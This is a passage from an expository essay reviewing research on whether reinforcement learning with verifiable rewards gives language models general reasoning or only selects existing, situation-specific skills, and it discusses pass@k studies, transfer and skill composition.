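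Millidge nonetheless agrees with Ord about the outcome. A run of reinforcement learning dramatically improves performance on the rewarded tasks and leaves performance on others unchanged or slightly worse, because only the rewarded tasks produce a training signal. On this view, pretraining doesn't generalize far either, and only seems to because predicting ordinary text involves so many different small tasks.

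The same post gives a reason to discount the Atari precedent. Those agents started from nothing and had to learn from reward alone how to interpret the screen and how to play, whereas a language model starts with most of what it needs. Millidge thinks this is also why reinforcement learning fails when the base model almost never succeeds, and why developers add a stage of "mid-training" on material similar to the tasks they will reward. Because a language model has much more knowledge to carry from one task to another than the Atari agents had, its failures to transfer need some other explanation.

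### What gradient descent adopts

Training can favor a worse method if the model already uses it more often. Suppose a base model answers word problems with a general method 5% of the time, and this method succeeds in 80% of those attempts. In 60% of its answers it uses a shortcut, such as multiplying the two numbers nearest the word "each", which works half the time on the training problems. Its remaining answers all fail. The simplest kind of policy-gradient training reinforces each approach in proportion to its share of the answers multiplied by the gap between its success rate and the average success rate, so at first it reinforces the shortcut about four times as strongly as the general method.

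| Approach | Share of answers | Success on one kind of problem | Push | Average success on ten kinds | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 5% | 80% | +0.023 | 80% | +0.037 |
| Shortcut | 60% | 50% | +0.096 | 5% | −0.012 |
| Everything else | 35% | 0% | −0.119 | 0% | −0.025 |

When all the training problems are of one kind, training reinforces the shortcut about four times as strongly as the general method, only because the model already uses the shortcut so often. Over a long run, the general method would catch up because it is more accurate. But if the shortcut were equally accurate on the training problems, the reward would never favour the general method, and the difference between them would show only on other problems.

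The last two columns describe training on ten kinds of problem, only one of which the shortcut solves. The model relies on the shortcut less and less from the first step. But this assumes that the model treats all ten kinds alike. If it can tell them apart, it may learn a different shortcut for each and become a collection of situation-specific responses.

In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan describes the two outcomes as patterns and generators. A generator is the rule that produced the data, and a pattern is any regularity that fits the data. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets quite well by adding circles to circles, but they could have kept adding them forever without finding the law of gravity. Krishnan once tried to learn poker the same way, from wins and losses alone, and he picked up some decent betting habits but didn't make much money.

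Krishnan also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on cellular automata. These are rows of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule, and the networks struggled to recover the rules. He cites other researchers whose model predicted planets' orbits well by approximation, without finding the law behind them. Krishnan concedes in a footnote that this result shows only that the network didn't find the law when it trained on predicting the next token. The network may still have been able to represent the law. None of these experiments involved training by reward, so they bear on the third premise only by analogy.

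He supports this argument with a theorem by E. Mark Gold about learning from positive examples. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and has to name the set they come from. It might be all even numbers, or only those up to 8. If the learner guesses "all even numbers" and the true set stops at 8, no further example will reveal the mistake. If it always guesses the smallest set that fits, it will never settle on "all even numbers" when that is the right answer. Gold proved that for rich enough collections of possible sets, no learner can be sure of reaching the right one from positive examples alone.

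RLVR is in a better position because it supplies negative examples. If the checker rejects 10, the learner can infer that the set stops at 8. Krishnan accepts that reasoning loosens the constraint in this way but thinks the problem recurs, because the model now learns patterns of reasoning that can also fit the training tasks for the wrong reasons. That is possible, but Gold's theorem no longer supports it. The theorem is about whether a learner is guaranteed to find exactly the right rule, and an approximate rule can still be useful, as Newton's law of gravity is.

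### Environments for every valued task

The fourth premise is a fact about the industry. Reflection used nearly a million tasks for a single model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which language models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He also quotes Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors and PhDs to write questions and example answers aimed at particular skills. *Large language models are general but not that general*, an essay from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes the similar point that once developers had used up the open web, further progress became harder and they had to work on one task after another.

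Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, as people do, and all this preparation is pointless, or they won't, and AI with human-like abilities is not close. He describes a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. Every laboratory prepares its slides a little differently, and every job involves hundreds of such small judgements, which a new colleague can learn to make without anyone building a training program first.

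The example is a good one, but the dilemma leaves out many intermediate possibilities. Even excellent learners can benefit from preparation. Hospitals hire doctors who learn well on the job, but still require them to have gone to medical school. Patel anticipates part of this reply and agrees that it makes sense to train a model once, before release, so that every copy can use browsers and terminals. But he argues that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, which models have no efficient way to learn. That may well limit how useful models are, but it doesn't show that the skills they acquire in training are narrow.

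He also addresses the claim that developers are building these skills only to create an automated AI researcher, which would solve the problem of learning. He replies that such a researcher wouldn't need to make consultants' slides, so developers who train models to make them must expect those models to generalize poorly. But a company might train on slides simply to sell to consultants, who are already paying customers. It might also buy a wide range of environments in the hope that variety itself will teach general habits. Any of these motives could lead to the same spending, so the spending is weak evidence about what the training produces.

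That hope has an argument behind it. Learning a separate rule for each kind of task becomes expensive as the kinds multiply, whereas a model has to learn a shared method only once. Let n be the number of kinds of task, c the cost of learning a separate rule for one kind, M the cost of learning a shared method, and a the cost of adapting that method to each kind. If a is smaller than c, sharing is cheaper when

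M + n·a < n·c, or equivalently n > M / (c − a)

If each kind of task requires 100 units for a separate rule, while a shared method requires 10,000 units plus 20 to adapt it to each kind, the shared method requires fewer units in total once there are more than 125 kinds. Pang and Wang's experiment is consistent with this, since a second kind of puzzle restored much of the accuracy their model had lost, though two kinds provide little variety.

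The strength of the argument depends on what the units measure. If they are parameters, the argument is weak, because large networks have room for enormous numbers of separate rules and nothing requires a compact solution. Training does often include a penalty on large parameter values, and some researchers think this favours compact solutions. Others answer that a network with small parameter values doesn't necessarily have a short description.

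The argument is stronger if the units are bits of reward. Each separate rule has to be learned from its own successes, and each answer provides at most one bit, so a shared method needs far less reward information. The lookup argument assumes that information is scarce and tasks are abundant, but together these conditions favor a general method. The weak point is c, the number of bits needed to learn each separate rule. If the base model already contains the specialized rules and training only has to switch them on, c may be close to zero, and a shared method would then save almost nothing.

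In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave language models algorithmic tasks in esoteric programming languages, which are deliberately strange and rarely used. They found that the models' reasoning was overfitted to their training data and transferred poorly. A supporter of the lookup picture would expect this result. But the remedy named in the paper's title is to introduce reward earlier, during pretraining, so the same failure can lead people to opposite views about reinforcement learning.

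### New situations and general search

Another reply to the claim that gradient descent favors shortcuts is that stored responses are useless in new situations. If an agent keeps meeting new situations and loses reward when it fails in them, training pushes it towards procedures that can work out a response on the spot. The main candidate is general-purpose search, a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it.

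A planner can find a solution without listing and testing every possible plan. Someone moving a piano from Leeds to a fourth-floor flat in Naples starts with the hardest constraint, probably the staircase, and ignores the rest. Once they have settled on a crane, they look for a day when it is free, and then for a lorry. Computer scientists call the first step problem relaxation. Dropping some constraints makes the problem easier, and the solution to the easier version guides the search for a full plan. The method also works for exam timetables and proofs, so a system that has learned it can produce new rules of thumb when its old ones no longer apply.

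Search also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same type. Finding a lorry is also a planning problem, so the same procedure can handle it. A network that learns one procedure and applies it repeatedly needs less machinery than one with a separate routine for every sub-problem. A language model can apply the procedure repeatedly in its chain of thought.

Training could therefore plausibly produce general search, but how general it becomes depends on the kind of novelty in the training tasks. A program can generate a million different puzzles that all have the same structure. Pang and Wang's model, for example, learned a procedure that worked on new functions but often stopped using it on the altered puzzles. Training on constantly new puzzles had made the model more general only within one type of puzzle. To get methods that work in unfamiliar kinds of environment, developers would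 probably have to keep changing the kind of environment too.

### Wide coverage from the outside

The fifth premise explains why, if the lookup picture were true, so many people would wrongly believe that language models can reason. People mostly ask about common things, and benchmarks mostly cover popular subjects, which developers also train on. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* attributes the idea to François Chollet, who held that language models seem to reason only because they have seen so many problems to match new ones against.

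Thane Ruthenis gives a stark version of this argument in *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions from early 2025. Ruthenis pictures the problems a model can solve as separate points, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions appear in the training data, and Ruthenis argues that models seem to generalize beyond them only because people have a poor idea of what the data contain. Reinforcement learning would make models reliable in certain fixed environments, but they would fail badly anywhere else. Progress would then mean larger sets of templates, which let a model cope for longer before a task becomes too complicated for any of them.

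On this view, a model responds to a problem by finding the closest template and filling in the details, and a longer chain of thought helps it find a closer fit. A person can instead form a new picture of the problem and correct it until it matches. The model's method is like covering an irregular shape with ready-made paper cut-outs, while the person's is like drawing around its edge. Enough cut-outs can cover the shape as closely as needed, but a complicated shape requires an enormous number. This comparison assumes that a model can't adjust its templates. If it can test a template against the problem and change whatever doesn't fit, it is doing much of what the person does.

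*A Bear Case* also names a result that would count against it. Ruthenis didn't expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics and wrote that if they did, the other predictions might be invalid too. Reasoning models have since succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Ord notes, though one contest is far from all of mathematics. Its problems are new every year, so stored answers alone can't explain that success. Those who think models rely on templates can reply that Olympiad problems can often be solved with techniques from earlier contests. They can also reply that they would expect models to do best in mathematics, because its answers can be checked and developers chose it for extra training.

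Cunningham's draft, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, makes more precise predictions, although it concerns training in general, not just reinforcement learning. If models depend on similarity to their training data more than people do, then a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. For example, Cunningham predicts that a typical person would be a little worse at "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules, than at chess, while a typical model would be far worse.

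The draft allows one important exception, for rare tasks that divide into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked a model to multiply 132 by 832 and then name the capital of Bolivia, but both parts are routine. With 1,000 common subtasks, there are 10^15 different sequences of five, and nearly all of them have never been tried. A system that can split any such task correctly, do the parts and combine the results is already close to a general reasoner. The argument therefore depends on whether splitting tasks is itself a general skill or another response that works only for familiar combinations.

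Cunningham uses the same idea to explain why models do worse on tasks that take people longer. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain an unfamiliar one. If each part is familiar with probability q, independently of the others, then all n parts of a task are familiar with probability q^n. That probability falls to one half at about 69 parts when q is 99%, and at about 693 parts when q is 99.9%. A small increase in q would therefore multiply the length of task that a model can handle.

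Models have been completing longer tasks, but this doesn't favour either explanation, because the same formula applies if q is the chance of carrying out a step correctly. When reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, success on a 5-step task goes from 77% to 95%, and on a 50-step task from 8% to 61%. A general habit of checking one's work could raise reliability per step by that much without any new coverage.

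The theory also needs a way to measure similarity before the model is tested. If "sufficiently similar" only means that the model succeeded, no result could contradict the theory.

In some cases, a model's familiarity with a test is mistaken for skill. A comment on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes an example that the ARC Prize Foundation found in Google's Gemini 3. The model receives ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of colour. Yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours people see when they solve the puzzles on a screen. Its training data evidently included material about the test, even if it didn't include that particular puzzle. It is unclear how much this helped, since the colour scheme doesn't reveal the answers.

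The fifth premise is true, but it supports the lookup picture less than people who use it tend to think. Impressive results on familiar tasks are equally compatible with a lookup collection and with general reasoning, so they are not evidence for either.

### Whether the conclusion follows

All five premises hold if suitably weakened, but they would also be true of many students. A student gets marks only on the problems her teachers set, and often learns no more from a mark than whether she was right. She can pass with tricks, practises whatever earns marks, and looks cleverer in the subjects she practises than in others. Some of these students end up with a collection of tricks, while others learn methods they can use for the rest of their lives. The premises describe conditions under which a collection of situation-specific responses could form, but they don't show that one must.

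The conclusion also requires that separate responses remain easier to learn than a shared method, even across the range of tasks that developers now use. This is often true for a model trained on one kind of puzzle. For a model trained on hundreds of kinds, it depends on two things that none of the essays establishes: how sharply the model tells the kinds apart and how many specialized routines it already has from pretraining.

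A more modest conclusion has better support. Some commentators hold that pretraining gives a model knowledge of almost everything but only a weak ability to reason from the information it is given, and that RLVR makes this ability strong in the subjects it covers. The model can then reason through new problems in those subjects, but well outside them it reasons only as well as it did after pretraining. This agrees with what Ord and Millidge expect, and it accounts for solutions to new problems without treating them all as stored answers.

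Critics of this view object that many of the habits RLVR rewards, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and knowing which of one's own skills to trust, are useful in almost every subject. At least some of the gain should therefore spread. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* develops the hypothesis that models are "hungry for domain data", meaning that their abilities grow mainly where developers supply relevant training material. But it also cites evidence against this hypothesis, which is that models seem to be improving in many areas at once, and it gives only about a 20% chance that the need for domain data will seriously slow AI progress.

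Even if the skills stay local, the range of subjects they cover may grow. People currently decide which subjects get training environments, and building them takes time and money. A model could extend its own collection of skills if it could recognize a gap in its abilities, write suitable practice problems with a reliable checker, and train on them. Each new skill might be as narrow as before. But if the process took only a moderate amount of data and computing, the system would meet the definition of a general reasoner, because it could learn to handle problems unlike those it started with.

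## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

If pretraining has already given a model the routines it needs, reinforcement learning may only teach it to use the right ones more often. Researchers test this by letting the base model try each problem many times. If it eventually solves the same problems as the model trained with reinforcement learning, that training has probably made rare successes more common. If it keeps failing, the training may have added a new ability. Researchers have reported both results, and part of their disagreement comes from how they count successes.

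### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer among k samples. Drawing only k answers gives an erratic estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain no correct answer. In the prime-number example, the model wrote four answers and one was right. There are six ways to choose two of the four, and three of them leave out the right answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. A model's pass@k on a whole test is the average over the test's problems.

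Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on 90% of the problems in a test, and no chance on the rest. Reinforcement learning turns it into a model with a 90% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems and no chance on the others. If attempts are independent, a model with success chance p solves a problem within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. That gives these scores:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
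|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 16% | 80% |
| 100 | 78% | 80% |
| 256 | 89% | 80% |

The base model solves more of the test than the trained model once each has 109 attempts per problem. The trained model is still a much better choice for anyone who reads only one answer. The base model's advantage helps only someone who can pick out the right answer from 256 attempts, for example by running each program on test cases.

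### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in this way. They compared models that other teams had trained with RLVR to the base models those teams had started from. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion, on six tests that ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested programming, and mathematics problems that include pictures. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The paper received a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and several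 later studies respond to it.

The team also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

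Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while the score at 256 attempts fell by less than one point. After that, the model kept improving on the problems it was practising but hardly improved on new ones, which suggests overfitting. Most of the drop at 256 attempts came in this later period. These figures are good evidence that long training on a small set of problems narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence about training on a million varied tasks. When the team compared six versions of the update on a second test, MATH-500, all six trained models finished ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, but by at most 1.2 points, which is better described as a tie.

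The lists of solved problems support the selection view more directly. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had missed. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Worked solutions from a stronger model can contain steps that the distilled model would never have tried on its own.

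A correct final answer can also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that a model could guess without working. Among the 18 that remained, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems each model solved least often. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems (a seventh was unclear), and the trained model to four of six. The sample is small, but it suggests that luck doesn't explain most of the result. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely to succeed because the program must pass a set of tests.

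Sound reasoning can be hard to recognize. The team presents one solution as an example of the base model's correct reasoning, but the solution contains two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is correct.

### Longer training

Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025): base models catch up only in fields where their earlier training was already thorough, and reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and they periodically replaced the copy so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt, although their graphs stop at 256 attempts.

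In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models and several larger ones, using far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some tasks. For each problem, they recorded whether the base model and the trained model each solved it at least once. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL.

| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained solved | Only base solved | Neither solved |
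|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance in sampling. A model that solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing 4,096 times in a row. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL lost more than three times as many problems as it gained. For Phi-4, the difference between 16 and 23 could easily be chance.

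The totals combine very different results on individual tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts the team plotted. Prolonged training therefore seems to have enabled the model to solve a few new problems, mostly outside mathematics, while leaving it unable to solve a larger number that the base model could.

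Some of the lost range may be specific to reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same collection of mathematics problems with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the model's range on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67% and the reinforcement-trained model 55%.

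### Combining old skills

Researchers can't easily prove that an ability is new to a base model when they can't inspect its training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes the vowels, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Applied in that order, they turn "planet" into "plnt" and then "plnttnlp".

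In the first stage, Llama 3.1 learned each function separately by fine-tuning on its own correct answers. In the second, it was given only the functions' names and had to work out the result. The team then tested it on combinations of functions that it hadn't practised in the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
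| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the earlier studies. But on problems with five functions, the lead of a model trained on one- and two-function problems grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill, and that tests which mix easy and hard problems can conceal it.

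Reinforcement learning may only have restored a skill that the first stage of training had damaged. Llama must have seen nested functions in code long before this experiment, but after the first stage fine-tuned it on about 116,000 single-function examples, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. However, fine-tuning on two-function problems didn't restore the skill. Reinforcement learning on the string problems also raised accuracy on a number puzzle from about 17% to 35%, though only in a model that had already learned the puzzle's basic steps. So whether reinforcement learning created the skill or restored it, the skill wasn't limited to the functions in the training problems.

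Models apparently learn to combine skills only when the training problems require it. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning mostly failed at problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation, finding that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills did not reliably teach models to combine them.

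Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, attribute the ability to combine steps to fine-tuning. In their experiments with programs that transform grids, models learned this from a handful of examples that allowed no shortcut, but not from ten times as many examples that did. Reinforcement learning then preserved the ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations. This conflicts with Yuan's result, but the studies used different tasks and fine-tuning data, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

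Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*) observed a small model develop a new method during reinforcement learning. They pretrained it on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded only correct final answers and checked every step it wrote. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into one valid jump and reuse these jumps on other problems. By contrast, fine-tuning the model on its own successes produced many invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning on simplifying logic circuits had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, a general language model. The trained model found short solutions within 16 attempts that the original rarely found within 1,024, and the jumps still worked when the variables changed.

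Both sides can cite this result as support, because each jump consists of steps the model could already do. But a student who learns to do three lines of algebra at once has learned something, even if she could already do each line. If a method counts as new only when no part of it existed before, almost nothing people learn would count as new.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled what a model learned at every stage to find out when each side is right. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but within reach. Models also needed a little earlier exposure to an unusual context to generalize to it. This would explain much of the conflict. Base models had already trained on a lot of mathematics, so reinforcement learning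 could add little there, whereas Yuan's model knew the parts of its problems but had barely begun to combine them.

### Why the metric can reverse the conclusion

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so any model, even one that typed at random, would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means that it can do so within some number of attempts, and the choice of that number can determine which model looks more capable.

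The choice matters even more for long tasks. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.1^20, or 10^-20, so nobody could sample enough answers to see it succeed. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time (0.95^20). On a pass@k graph, the task goes from impossible to feasible, even though the base model could already take every step. This is a serious objection to treating ProRL's results as proof of new methods, because the tasks on which its base model always failed seem to need long answers with many steps.

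Similar arithmetic weakens one of the main arguments for the selection view, which comes from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had base models write solutions and checked which token the trained version ranked highest at each position. The two versions differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model gave no single token a high probability. Where they differed, the trained version's top token was nearly always among the base model's five most probable. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing paths and teaches no new capability.

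But the base model can be very unlikely to produce a solution even when every token in it is plausible. If the solution depends on thirty uncertain choices and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time, the whole solution has a probability of about 10^-21. High-ranked tokens therefore don't show that the base model could have produced the answer, although low-ranked ones would have been evidence that reinforcement learning added something new.

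Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The team replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two models disagreed, and accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level. Both models always chose their most probable token, so this procedure reproduces the trained model's text. The test confirms only that the models rarely disagree, which the researchers already knew.

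Akgül and colleagues' practical result is more persuasive. They sampled a total of 1,000 answers to 50 problems from each base model and adjusted the model only at the positions where it was uncertain, which cost about $4 for most models. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems. They describe their method as free of reinforcement learning, but it weights each answer by the same kind of advantage as GRPO, so it looks more like one round of reinforcement learning on stored answers. The right-or-wrong results of 1,000 answers carry at most 1,000 bits of information, so the model must already have had most of what it used to solve the problems.

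Uneven comparisons can also exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that researchers often give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few. When they gave both models the same number of attempts and matched the prompts and test versions, several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared. But CoT-pass@k, a stricter measure that requires a valid chain of thought as well as a correct answer, often shows larger gains from RLVR than pass@k does. Counting only final answers hides part of the improvement if trained models reason more soundly and base models get more answers by luck.

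### Learning when to use a method

Most of these results fit the explanation that imitation teaches a model how to make the moves of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to make them. Pretraining and fine-tuning supply plenty of examples of people backtracking, questioning an assumption or switching to another strategy. A model has more trouble learning from these examples which move to make at a given point, because that depends on the subject and on what the model itself does well. Reinforcement learning provides this information by rewarding the model's own attempts.

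Supporters of this view credit imitation with most of what language models can do. Suppose random typing would solve a task with probability 10^-100. If imitation raises that to 0.1% and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, imitation has contributed a factor of 10^97, or about 322 bits, and reinforcement learning a factor of 900, or about 10 bits. Ord's figures for the information in each kind of training also support this view. The calculation is correct, but most of the 322 bits may have gone into writing grammatical sentences on the right subject, so the ratio is weak evidence about where the reasoning came from. The last 10 bits also turn a model that nearly always fails into one that people can use.

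Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about timing by steering base models. Steering means adding chosen numbers to a network's internal values while it generates text, without changing its parameters, to push it towards a behaviour such as checking a result. If a base model reasons much better when something else chooses when to use each behaviour, it must already be capable of those behaviours. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to coordinate mechanisms they already have, while distillation installs new ones. That agrees with Yue's finding that distillation widened a model's range. Both studies used open models that are far behind today's best, and training methods have changed since.

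Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give the clearest demonstration of selection in *Select and Improve*, because they chose which methods were available to the model. Their problems used symbols for the numbers 0 to 10 and arithmetic that wraps around, so that adding 1 to 10 gives 0. Some problems gave a starting value and a list of steps and asked for the result. Others gave the steps and the result and asked for the starting value. A model could solve either kind by working forwards through the steps or backwards from the end, but working forwards suited the first kind and working backwards suited the second.

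The team fine-tuned one model on forward solutions only, one on backward solutions only, and one on a random mixture of the two. All three solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning followed, on problems with six to nine steps:

| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 50% |
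| Both, chosen at random | at least 95% |

The third model had learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. It also made fewer mistakes after it had chosen the right method, so training improved the methods as well as the choice between them. The other two models never developed the method they lacked, even though it would have earned them far more reward. Training can therefore stall when a model lacks a method that it could have learned from a few thousand worked examples. The models were small and the training runs were short, so this result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning producing new methods in other cases.

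### Lookup over procedures

The third model closely matches the definition of a conditional lookup collection. If reinforcement learning works mainly by selecting abilities the model already has, then much of what it teaches is which procedure to look up in a given situation.

The procedures may still be general. Working backwards through a list of steps succeeds with numbers that never appeared together in training, and it is useful for much more than clock arithmetic. A model can also use several procedures in sequence, and training may have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, as with Cunningham's common subtasks. A model that selected suitable procedures at each step could solve problems quite unlike its training problems without needing any new procedures.

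Whether the model would choose well depends on what it has learned to respond to. It might work backwards whenever a problem contains the words "what is x", and it would then go wrong if the question were phrased differently. It might instead start forwards, find that it can't compute anything because the first value is missing, and then work backwards. That is also a rule about which response fits which situation, but the situation is the state of the model's own work, and people get stuck without a starting value in almost every subject.

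## Experiments on transfer to harder tasks and other subjects

Researchers need to control what a model is trained on to find out whether it picks a suitable method for an unfamiliar problem. Some train a model on one task and then test it on a harder version or one with different rules. Others train it in one subject, such as mathematics, and test it in another, such as law.

### Running a function backwards

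In Pang and Wang's digit puzzles, the task is to find inputs x that a function f turns into a given output y. The researchers wrote 24 functions that can each turn different inputs into the same output, used 18 for training and kept six for testing. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for 200 updates on a set of 50,000 puzzles. Apart from similar puzzles with the six unfamiliar functions, on which it reached about 90%, the researchers gave it four harder tests:

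| Test | What changed |
|---|---|
| More answers | Three to six inputs to find instead of two |
| Longer outputs | Outputs of six to ten digits instead of four to six |
| Longer outputs and more answers | Both of these changes |
| Length change | New functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input |

The researchers call working backwards from the code derivation, and guessing whole strings enumeration. One length-change puzzle asks for three inputs that produce 424331344. Its function adds the first and last input digits, divides the sum by 5 and writes down the remainder. It then writes down the remainder of each digit in between. Derivation takes only a few lines:

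1. The output has nine digits, so the input has ten.
2. The eight middle digits must leave the remainders 2, 4, 3, 3, 1, 3, 4 and 4, so they can be 24331344.
3. The first and last digits must add up to 4, 9 or 14. The pairs 4 and 0, 3 and 1, and 2 and 2 all work.
4. Three answers are therefore 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442.

A model that tries inputs one by one might start with 1234567890, work out that it gives 123401234, and try another string. Each middle digit has two possible values and the end digits have 20 possible pairs, so 2^8 × 20 = 5,120 of the ten billion possible inputs are correct, or about one in two million. The model's limit of 8,192 tokens allows a few hundred guesses at most.

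Pang and Wang had another language model label the strategy in each answer, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 sampled answers. The share of answers that used derivation fell from 85% on the familiar kind of puzzle to under half on each of the three tests with longer outputs or changed lengths.

The choice of strategy can't explain all of the drop in accuracy on the length-change test. The model often abandoned derivation, which was a good method, but it also carried derivation out badly when it used it. It used derivation in 48% of its answers, and 6% of all its answers were right. Even if every right answer came from derivation, the model succeeded in only about one in eight of the answers where it used that method.

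### Why puzzles with one solution helped

Pang and Wang also trained the same starting model on an equal mixture of these puzzles and puzzles with only one solution. A typical one-solution function reverses the input and adds 1 to every digit. Accuracy on the familiar kind of puzzle hardly changed, but on the length-change test the model's use of derivation rose from 48% to 92% and its accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two repetitions gave similar results. More frequent derivation alone would have raised accuracy to only about 12%, so the mixture apparently also made the model better at carrying out derivation.

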